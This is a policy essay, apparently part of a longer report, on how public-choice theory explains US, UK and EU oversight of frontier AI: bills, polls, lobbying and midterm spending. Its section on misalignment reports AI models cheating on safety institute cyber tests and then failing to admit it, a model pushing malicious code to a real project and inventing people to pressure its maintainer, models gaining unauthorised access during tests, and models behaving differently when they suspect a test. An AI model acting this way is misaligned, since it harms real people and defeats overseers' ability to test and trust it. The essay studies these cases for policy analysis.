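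Mjreard, another of Tabarrok's commenters, pointed out that safety advocates can compete as one more organised group. The history of the FRONTIER Act, the bill Hashim used for comparison, suggests they can. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the first draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. The version introduced in July would have overridden fewer. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported it, these included new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The revised version would not override stronger state laws at all.

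So critics of the bill kept winning on the point they cared about most. The Hugging Face break-in probably helped them, and the bill has not passed and can still change. Advocates also depend on donors and volunteers, who may lose interest, while developers will have a financial stake in the rules for as long as the rules exist.

### Did governments ignore misalignment?

Tabarrok expected governments to write some rules about misuse, but he thought no government would seriously consider regulating misalignment. This was doubtful even when he wrote it, because the European Parliament had approved the AI Act a month earlier, and the Act's preamble lists loss of control over models that do not follow human intentions as a risk.

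Britain offers the clearest evidence against the prediction. In November 2023 its government set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) to test frontier models. In 2026 the institute gave five leading models 475 cybersecurity tests each. All five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or attacking systems unrelated to the task. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models identified their own conduct as wrong less than half the time when researchers asked them about it. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, so the institute thinks the problem lies more in how developers train models than in how capable the models are.

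Kumari describes a more serious case from July 2026 in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. This attempt also failed.

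The institute then replayed the situation in simulation to find out why the model had done this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. By running and publishing these experiments, the institute showed that it was not ignoring misalignment.

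Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, worried instead that governments would be worse at alignment than companies. The July incident gives him some support, because AISI itself had given the agents internet access. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes Anthropic's view that its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But companies made similar mistakes. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reports that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests the company believed were offline.

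The institute responded by pausing its riskiest cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, reconsidered how it designed them, and could resume most of its work by 1 October. This is reassuring evidence about a small expert body that tests other people's models, but weaker evidence of how well a ministry would train its own.

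The institute cannot approve or ban a model, and it gets access through voluntary agreements, so a developer embarrassed by one report could refuse to cooperate with the next. Its grant programme for alignment research, which offered up to £1 million, has closed to applicants. AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other grants.

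The Biden administration founded the American institute as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Removing "safety" from the name seemed to support Tabarrok's view, but eighteen months later, members of Congress wanted to give CAISI or a similar body powers its founders never had.

American bills also address misalignment. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the government to study "scheming behaviors" in advanced AI. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the July bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls. Tabarrok was wrong that governments would pay no attention to misalignment, but he has been closer to the truth about binding action.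 By early December 2026, neither Britain nor the United States had a national law requiring developers to prevent misalignment.

### Approval without a law

The American government had nevertheless begun deciding which models companies could release. Bullock traces the administration's change of attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. On 2 June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary vetting of advanced models. Later that month the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which forced the company to suspend access. The government had lifted the controls by 30 June. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning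 think tank, regards this as de facto government approval.

Trump's position on AI regulation shifted several times. On 14 September, two days after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, Trump dismissed the idea that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In October he set up a task force on superintelligence and backed a voluntary agreement with companies that he called "morally binding." Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation." By 4 December, his task force had given developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

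The one real advantage of governing this way is speed. Officials restricted two models and lifted the restrictions within a month, while a new law can take years. But without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether officials approved a model because it was safe. A developer that wants approval has reason to please the president as well as pass the tests. A president who stops believing in the danger can also abandon the arrangement without asking Congress. *Trump v. Slaughter* would make it hard for any agency head to resist the president.

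Tabarrok's critique therefore applies especially to informal control. How strongly it applies to the more formal kinds of top-down oversight depends on how much each relies on the patience of whoever is in office.

### Disclosure duties and the European timetable

A disclosure law requires developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report accidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. Such duties are fairly cheap, they take no product away from voters, and no official has to block a popular model. Politicians therefore have little to gain by repealing them before an election. But disclosure alone does not remove a danger, because somebody else has to act on the information. A company can also still choose which tests to run.

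The European AI Act combines disclosure with stronger duties, though parts of it proved hard to keep on schedule. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and can face fines of up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. These duties took effect in August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as scheduled, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

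The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply that same day, but European legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Soares (2026) points out in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the act does not apply to systems already on sale when the rules begin, unless the seller substantially changes them or intends them for public authorities. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 might never have to comply, while one that spends two more months testing it would have to comply from the first day.

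Soares cites campaigners' figures showing that 69 percent of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent with non-governmental organisations. These figures are consistent with capture but don't prove it, because the late arrival of technical standards that companies needed could also explain the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also objects to the delay, but argues that the act demands too much and that legislators gained time without fixing it.

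The rules for frontier developers stayed on schedule, even though Olson's theory might suggest that a few rich companies would win a delay more easily than thousands of smaller ones. The difference may be that most frontier developers are foreign, whereas the businesses that sell or use high-risk systems employ voters in every member state. If so, a country may find it easier to regulate AI companies based elsewhere.

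### Licensing and the three American bills

Licensing lets an authority stop a model before its release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and therefore under the president, and would let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would check the models | What the government could do |
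|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Set safety standards, block release, and limit how fast capabilities grow |

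The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before they sold them, which matters because a misaligned model could do damage inside the company that built it. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, because Maloy is a Republican.

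The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most requirements would apply to developers from September 2028, two months before a presidential election. Hashim and colleagues call this a very long wait given the pace of the technology. Such delays are also a familiar way to pass a policy investment, because legislators can take credit now and leave the costs for later.

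Licensing also depends on having people who can do the checks well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a rule requiring checks before release would constrain developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to enforce it. It suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. Private testers would be especially vulnerable to pressure from developers if developers could choose and pay them. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and those agencies gave their top rating to many securities that later collapsed.

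Some kinds of licensing would give politicians far more discretion. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring any AI company worth at least $1 billion to hold a charter from Congress, with reapproval every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the idea comes from the oversight of national banks. Legislators would vote on whether individual companies survive, which would give each company a very strong incentive to win them over. This would create the kind of market for political favours that Stigler described. The Second Bank of the United States also depended on Congress to renew its charter, and it did not survive.

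### A state-run project

Governments could also take over frontier development themselves. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have officials consider nationalisation among other options, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* by MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence. A single project would end the race between domestic companies. A government would also bear more of the harm from a national disaster than shareholders would, so it might be willing to spend another year on tests.

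But the same people would be building the models and judging whether they were safe, with military secrecy to protect them from criticism. In December 1949, for example, operators at Hanford, a government plutonium works in Washington State that supplied the American nuclear weapons programme, released radioactive iodine over the surrounding area in a secret experiment. The public learned of it in 1986. Private companies have hidden dangers too, but they can't classify the evidence. Cleaning up Hanford will cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and most of that will fall on taxpayers born after the plant's managers made their decisions.

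Ngo also worried about totalitarianism. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can limit what rulers do by refusing to cooperate. A government that controlled AI capable of doing most of their work would need them less. This danger does not depend on short-sightedness, since a ruler who planned to stay in power for 50 years would have more reason to build such a system than one who expected to leave in four.

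### An international agency

Kokotajlo suggested an international project under the United Nations. This would address harm that crosses borders better than any national law could, because a body accountable to the whole world would count all of the harm. It would also remove much of the military competition, if every major power joined and kept its promises.

The difficulty is getting states to join. In 1946 the United States proposed a United Nations authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans offered to give up their bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first. The two states faced a commitment problem, since neither trusted the other to keep its side later, and the plan failed.

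An agreement can also fail after countries have signed it. International inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s, but learned only after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme. Frontier AI might be easier to monitor for now, because training the largest models takes data centres that use as much electricity as a city. A stolen model or a more efficient training method would be much harder to detect.

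More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the American government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a smaller step, a direct line to China for AI emergencies, like the one between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. A direct line requires very little of either country, so a change of government is less likely to end it.

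### Why simple rules may resist capture

Disclosure duties stand up to Tabarrok's critique best, because they require little of politicians and leave officials few favours to give. Licensing can hold up fairly well if the law fixes what a model must not do, but it does much worse if officials weigh each model's benefits and risks as they see fit. A state-run project is the most vulnerable to the critique, since it combines military ambition with secrecy. An international agency would have the best incentives, but it is the hardest to create.

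One argument for fixed limits is that they make improper approvals easier for outsiders to spot. Suppose an official could earn $2 million in later consulting work by approving a model that should fail, but would lose $5 million in career prospects and penalties if caught. If the law sets a numerical limit and the agency publishes the model's score, anyone can compare the two, so the chance of exposure might be 90 percent. The expected loss is then $4.5 million, and the official rejects the model. If the law only requires that benefits outweigh risks, hardly anyone could prove that the approval was wrong, so the chance of exposure might be 10 percent. The expected loss is then $500,000, and the official approves the model.

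Fixed limits also give the industry fewer chances to win. Suppose an agency with wide discretion has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model each time a developer lobbies it. Over 20 such models, it would approve two on average, and its chance of stopping all 20 would be 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. Now suppose the legislature writes a fixed limit instead, and lobbyists have a 30 percent chance of making it useless. If they succeed, all 20 models get through, so the average is six. The fixed limit lets through more dangerous models on average, but its chance of stopping all 20 is 70 percent.

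Agency discretion may be better when a mistake does limited damage and officials can learn from it, but a fixed limit is better when a single mistake could be irreversible. That holds even though lobbyists are more likely to defeat the limit than to win any particular case before the agency.

Simple rules have a serious weakness too, because companies learn to pass the test. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to reduce their emissions only when they detected an official test. An AI model may behave differently in a test even if nobody programmed it to, and the AISI experiments show how readily a model can conclude that its surroundings are simulated. A limit can also become outdated. The European threshold of 10²⁵ calculations is easy to check, but a more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model below it.

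One way to deal with this is to let officials choose the tests but not what happens when a model fails them. They could change the tests as often as they liked, and keep them secret until a developer submitted a model. If the model failed, the law would stop its release, and nobody could grant an exemption. A developer could still lobby for easier tests, but only before knowing exactly which ones its model would face.

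The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to write such a law. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk with numbers, including death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. But the risk must also be "foreseeable and material," and no test can settle whether it is. Officials will have to use judgement about dangers that nobody has learned to measure. For those dangers, the law could let them impose an emergency stop but not waive a fixed limit. This would prevent the exemptions that developers want most, but a president could use an emergency stop to punish a company for political reasons. Each stop should therefore expire after a few weeks unless the agency publishes evidence that a court can examine.

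## Have elections and lobbying strengthened or weakened AI oversight so far?

A strict limit on dangerous models protects nobody if the industry can stop legislators from passing it. Callander, a political economist at Stanford, describes regulating a new technology as a race between policymakers learning what rules it needs and companies gaining the power to block those rules.

### Learning too late

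If scientists could find every danger in a laboratory, a government could hold the industry back until they had finished. Callander assumes instead that people discover most of a technology's effects on society by using it widely. The race then has four steps:

1. While the industry is small, a legislature could pass almost any rule, but nobody knows which one would be best.
2. The industry grows, more people use its products, and policymakers see which harms are real.
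3. The same growth gives companies more money, more employees and more customers who would object to restrictions.
4. By the time policymakers know what rule to write, the industry may be able to block it.

In an invented example, the industry earns $10 billion in its first year. Policymakers will know what rule to write once customers have spent $100 billion in total, and companies can block any rule once they earn $60 billion a year. If revenue doubles every year, total spending passes $100 billion in year 4, when annual revenue is $80 billion, so the rule fails. If revenue grows by 25 percent a year, total spending passes $100 billion in year 6, when annual revenue is about $31 billion, so the rule can pass. With slower growth, policymakers learn what rule to write two years later, but before companies can block it.

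Companies may understand the harms of AI before anyone else does. Callander notes that they have little reason to share bad news about a product they hope to sell, and that competition between them makes this worse.

The race can also reduce the range of methods companies try. The first companies can lobby for standards that favour their own methods, so a newcomer with a different method risks a ban just as it starts to win customers. Copying the leaders is safer, so newcomers may abandon other methods before anyone learns whether those methods would have produced models that are easier to control.

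If this account is right, the industry should become harder to regulate each year, the rules that pass should favor the companies that came first, and opinion polls should be a poor guide to what legislatures do.

Callander suggests that Congress put a dedicated agency in charge of AI before the industry becomes strong. Taking away the agency's powers would require a new law, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate. Callander asks how different finance might look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s rather than after them. Congress could also name an existing agency in advance, so that companies cannot choose the friendliest one. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, though, such an agency would have to answer to the president.

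The second remedy is to keep market power from becoming political power. Callander would let companies grow, but would separate the parts of the industry with the most money from the parts that employ many people or have a popular message. For example, a company that trains models might not be allowed to sell apps that use them. A divided industry might lobby against itself, and legislators might learn from one company what its rivals would have kept quiet.

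By December 2026 the United States had adopted neither remedy, so its recent history is a test of how the race goes without them.

### What Americans say they want

In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast," 27 percent said "about right" and 8 percent said "too slow," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, while only about half said the same about promoting innovation.

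In a CNBC poll of 1,000 registered voters later that month, 52 percent wanted companies to pause developing advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules, and 32 percent wanted development to continue so that the country would not fall behind China, according to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*. A pause until Congress acts could last three months or ten years, and people who chose it may have had very different lengths in mind. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September poll in which most Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely.

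Small differences in wording can change these results a lot. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73 percent said they were very (38 percent) or somewhat (35 percent) concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival." But when ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about specific risks in October, only 33 percent said there was a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Both results can be right, because somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent could be very concerned and still not call the risk high.

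Questions about who should regulate AI are even easier to slant. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), published by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that only 16 percent of voters would bar states from regulating AI. In a survey for another advocacy group, Building America's Future, 53 percent preferred one national standard and 33 percent preferred letting each state set its own (Reyner, 2025, *Fabrizio Poll*).

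These two polls conflict less than they seem to, because half of the AI Policy Institute's respondents would let states act only until Congress passes federal rules. Another 16 percent would bar state rules altogether, so about two-thirds could accept a national standard in the end. Most of that two-thirds would not accept an end to state rules before Congress had written its own.

Roser compared five random-sample surveys and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in every survey. The wording changes the size of the majority, but most Americans almost certainly want more caution than they are getting.

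### Did AI decide votes?

Politicians can safely ignore what a majority wants on one issue if that majority votes on other issues. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails for AI. The question included no other information about the candidate. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) describes a March survey in which people had to choose between issues. AI ranked 30th out of 40, although it was gaining importance faster than any other issue.

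Polls taken around the November midterms conflict in the same way. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) describes an NBC exit poll in which 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, as saying that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent.

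The NBC poll let people call data centres a major factor without ranking them against other issues. A voter could say the same of prices and corruption, and still name prices when a pollster asks what mattered most. Even 1 percent of voters is enough to matter in a close race, because if they switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two changes by two points.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 elections, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) found that most opponents of data centres voted Democratic. This doesn't show that the issue changed their votes, because Democrats were already much more opposed to data centres than Republicans were. The swing was also so large that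 campaigners can credit it to almost any issue they ran on.

### Why win rates do not measure influence

Two networks of political funds, both funded by AI money, spent heavily on the elections. Leading the Future wanted light national rules that would replace differing state ones. Its largest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First wanted stricter rules and opposed overriding state laws. Scripps News reports that its advocacy arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

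A Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit gives the two networks' results, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided at the time:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates supported | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 (85 percent) | 10 (59 percent) |

Funds favourable to the AI industry had a higher win rate than their opponents, but Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that they had struggled to turn their spending into victories. One of these funds, Leading the Future, had supported many candidates in safe seats, who would almost certainly have won without its help.

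Suppose a fund supports 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 50 percent chance. It can expect 42 of the 48 to win even if its money changes nothing. Suppose another fund supports 17 candidates in even races and raises each one's chance from 50 to 60 percent. It can expect about ten of the 17 to win, a much lower rate, although its money changes one or two results. The real candidates' chances were different, but the example shows that a fund can easily achieve a high win rate by supporting likely winners, even if it doesn't affect any results.

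A winning candidate may also do little for a donor. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. The group's advertisements often avoided AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that they focused on themes such as immigration and economic opportunity. People who voted for the group's candidates were therefore not necessarily endorsing its views on regulation.

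But win rates don't measure the effect of money on politicians whom nobody attacks. The cryptocurrency industry's fund, Fairshake, put $133 million into congressional races in 2024 and helped defeat several critics. A campaigner for AI regulation told the newspaper that members of both parties were "scared" of a repeat. If a legislator drops a bill to avoid such a campaign, the industry spends nothing and the win rate doesn't change. Supporters in safe seats can also be useful to the industry, because a member of Congress who takes a donor's call can help weaken or delay a bill.

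HR NEWS (2026), drawing on an analysis by The Intercept, reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of the money be spent on elections. But covering the network's other expenses can free it to spend more of its other donations on elections. Like the investors on the other side, Anthropic had commercial interests at stake, since strict rules might cost its rivals more or make its reputation for safety more valuable.

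### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight between the two networks was over a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a candidate for the seat and a New York State Assembly member who had written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. The district is so heavily Democratic that the party's June 2026 primary would effectively decide the race.

Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against Bores. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports that a fund in the Public First network spent about $15 million supporting him. HR NEWS puts that figure at about $13.2 million, based on federal filings. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, by 39 percent to 35.

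Bores lost even though he had more AI money behind him than against him, so his defeat was not clearly a victory for the industry. Lasher also had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a fund that Bloomberg backed spent $10 million to help him. Spending against Bores and for Lasher came to about $18 million in total, somewhat more than the AI safety network spent supporting Bores. Nobody can tell from one race with a four-point margin which of these advantages decided it.

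The attack advertisements focused on Bores's former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the federal immigration agency. Bores said he had left because of that work. Callander had hoped that a divided industry would give policymakers useful information, but Manhattan voters heard much more from this campaign about immigration than about how to make AI models safe.

The industry won, but many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Another major donor, Ron Conway, later said he would give no more. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two other state AI laws, won seats in Congress in November with Public First's help. A state legislator considering an AI bill could therefore see one discouraging result that year and two encouraging ones.

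### Weaker laws, but harder to remove

California shows what can happen between the first and last steps of Callander's race. In 2024 its legislature passed Wiener's SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by cost when a cheaper model in a sensitive use might be more dangerous. He also asked a group of experts for advice.

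A year later Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out the first bill's shutdown requirement and outside audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

New York's law became weaker too. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. The law still requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

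The weakening of these bills fits the theory of capture, but other explanations are possible. Newsom's objection was serious, and a governor could reasonably want to start with disclosure while people were still learning about the risks. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires proof that the companies caused the changes.

The industry and its allies then tried to stop states from acting at all, through federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state ones. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz proposed a version that would have taken federal funds from states that enforced such laws. The Senate removed the measure through an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). The vote was 99 to 1, but even Cruz voted for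 removal once defeat was certain, so the margin exaggerates how many senators had firmly opposed the idea.

Republican leaders failed again when they tried to attach pre-emption to another unrelated bill late that year. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal state laws by order. The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes several of the order's main steps as stalled in 2026, including the Commerce Department's list of objectionable laws.

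Threats can change state law even without a court ruling, though. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. The new law relies on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, so he may not have needed much pressure.

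In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a law under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development," as the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports, though they could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children. Three months later, the first draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, the largest developers would have faced audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

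There is a reasonable case for national rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an industry representative's complaint that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the information they may keep to do so. Complying with many such laws is hardest for small businesses. The argument is weaker against the California and New York safety laws, which resemble each other and place their main duties on the largest developers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected on the same panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI."

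As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws as a group. The latest version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws weaker than itself. Democrats will control Congress from January, but they will have 56 senators, most bills need 60 votes, and Trump can veto any that pass. A strict federal law would therefore need Republican support, while a law that cancelled strong state rules would need Democratic support. Neither looks easy to get, so the state laws are likely to survive for now.

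### Which predictions held?

Public choice theory was most accurate about what Congress would fail to do. Large majorities of the public wanted the government to control AI, yet by early December Congress had passed none of the main bills to regulate frontier developers. Olson's point that a majority can lose to a small organised group seems to explain this better than a lack of public support. But Congress is also slow and divided on many subjects that no rich industry cares about, so lobbying cannot be the only cause.

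The claim that the industry would grow steadily harder to regulate was less accurate. The industry had much larger political funds in 2026 than in early 2025, but its position on pre-emption weakened. The House had passed a ten-year bar on state AI laws, while the later bill would leave stronger state laws in place. Delay hurt the industry because every new state law gave another group of officials something to defend. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) quotes a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom who said that pre-emption gets harder the longer Congress waits.

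Callander's own account, in which public sympathy is a source of political weight, helps to explain why. The AI industry lost sympathy as it grew. In 2021, Pew found about two Americans more concerned than excited about AI for every one more excited than concerned. By 2026, according to Roser, the ratio was more than five to one. Growth gave the companies more money but also made their data centres, effects on jobs and security failures more visible. An industry with a less visible product might have followed the original prediction more closely.

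Stigler's theory has a mixed record. He expected established companies to use regulation to keep out smaller rivals, but California's law and the June draft in Congress both impose their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up faces fewer requirements than OpenAI does. However, the leading developers were publishing safety plans voluntarily before California required them. That fits Callander's expectation that rules will follow the habits of the first companies, although legislators could also have picked a familiar practice because they knew it was workable.

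Much of the money for stricter AI rules came from one frontier developer and from wealthy people worried about AI, so the public did not overcome Olson's free-rider problem by itself. This spending gave the safety side influence that millions of concerned citizens would have struggled to build, but also left it dependent on a few donors. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which critics called weak, shows that a company can want more regulation than its rivals do but less than many safety advocates do.

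Overall, lobbying seems to have weakened what states required of developers, while the fear of losing votes helped stop Congress from cancelling the states' rules. Elections have not yet produced binding federal oversight. The new Congress will be a better test of whether they can, because many of its members campaigned against the industry.

### Electricity bills, jobs and hacks

Americans fear distant dangers from AI, but nearer ones seem to affect their votes more. In the October survey by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65 percent saw a high risk of many lost jobs. About half as many saw a high risk of extinction. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent would support a new data centre in their area, falling to 23 percent if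 it added $5 a month to their electricity bill.

Most of the recent rise in opposition to local data centres probably came from something other than a growing fear of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose by 12 percentage points within months, to 61 percent, while broader opinions of AI stayed stable. When a New York Times and Siena poll asked about people's biggest worry, 32 percent named water or the environment and 18 percent a general distrust of AI, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). Some of the opposition could still express wider fears about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 percent when people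 could choose safety standards instead, though an extra option takes some support from the others in almost any poll.

Politicians can respond to these worries without making any model safer. In March 2026, the White House persuaded AI companies to sign voluntary pledges to build their own power plants. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had wanted the state to be the centre of AI development, but announced a halt to new data centre permits before losing in November. Both decisions responded to voters, but neither required a developer to test a model. A company that can't build in Texas can train the same model in another state. If enough places refused new data centres, a shortage of computing power might slow AI development, but it would slow careful developers as much as careless ones.

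Anger about jobs has similar limits. A government could tax AI companies and pay for retraining. That might help displaced workers a great deal, but the government could still not know whether the next model will obey its developer. Such measures could also make safety rules harder to pass if politicians can tell voters that they have already dealt with AI.

Hacks are different because the same precautions can reduce both present and future harm. Requiring developers to test whether a model can break into computers protects people from criminals now, and could also reveal a model that might one day escape its developer's control by the same means. Concern about smog similarly helped to remove lead from petrol.

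Oversight that depends on present harms will still have gaps where a distant danger has no present-day equivalent. For example, tests for hacking might not detect a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, so a company could pass them without addressing that problem. To cover it, legislators have to add requirements that few voters have asked for, and developers can lobby against them without angering many voters.

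## Can courts, markets, localities and citizens oversee powerful AI instead?

If legislators are slow to add safety requirements that few voters ask for, others may still be able to restrain developers. A court can make a company pay damages, an insurer can refuse to cover it, and a town can refuse to let it build there. None of them has to win a national election first. The main arguments for this kind of bottom-up oversight predate modern AI and mostly concern other problems.

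### The case for many overseers

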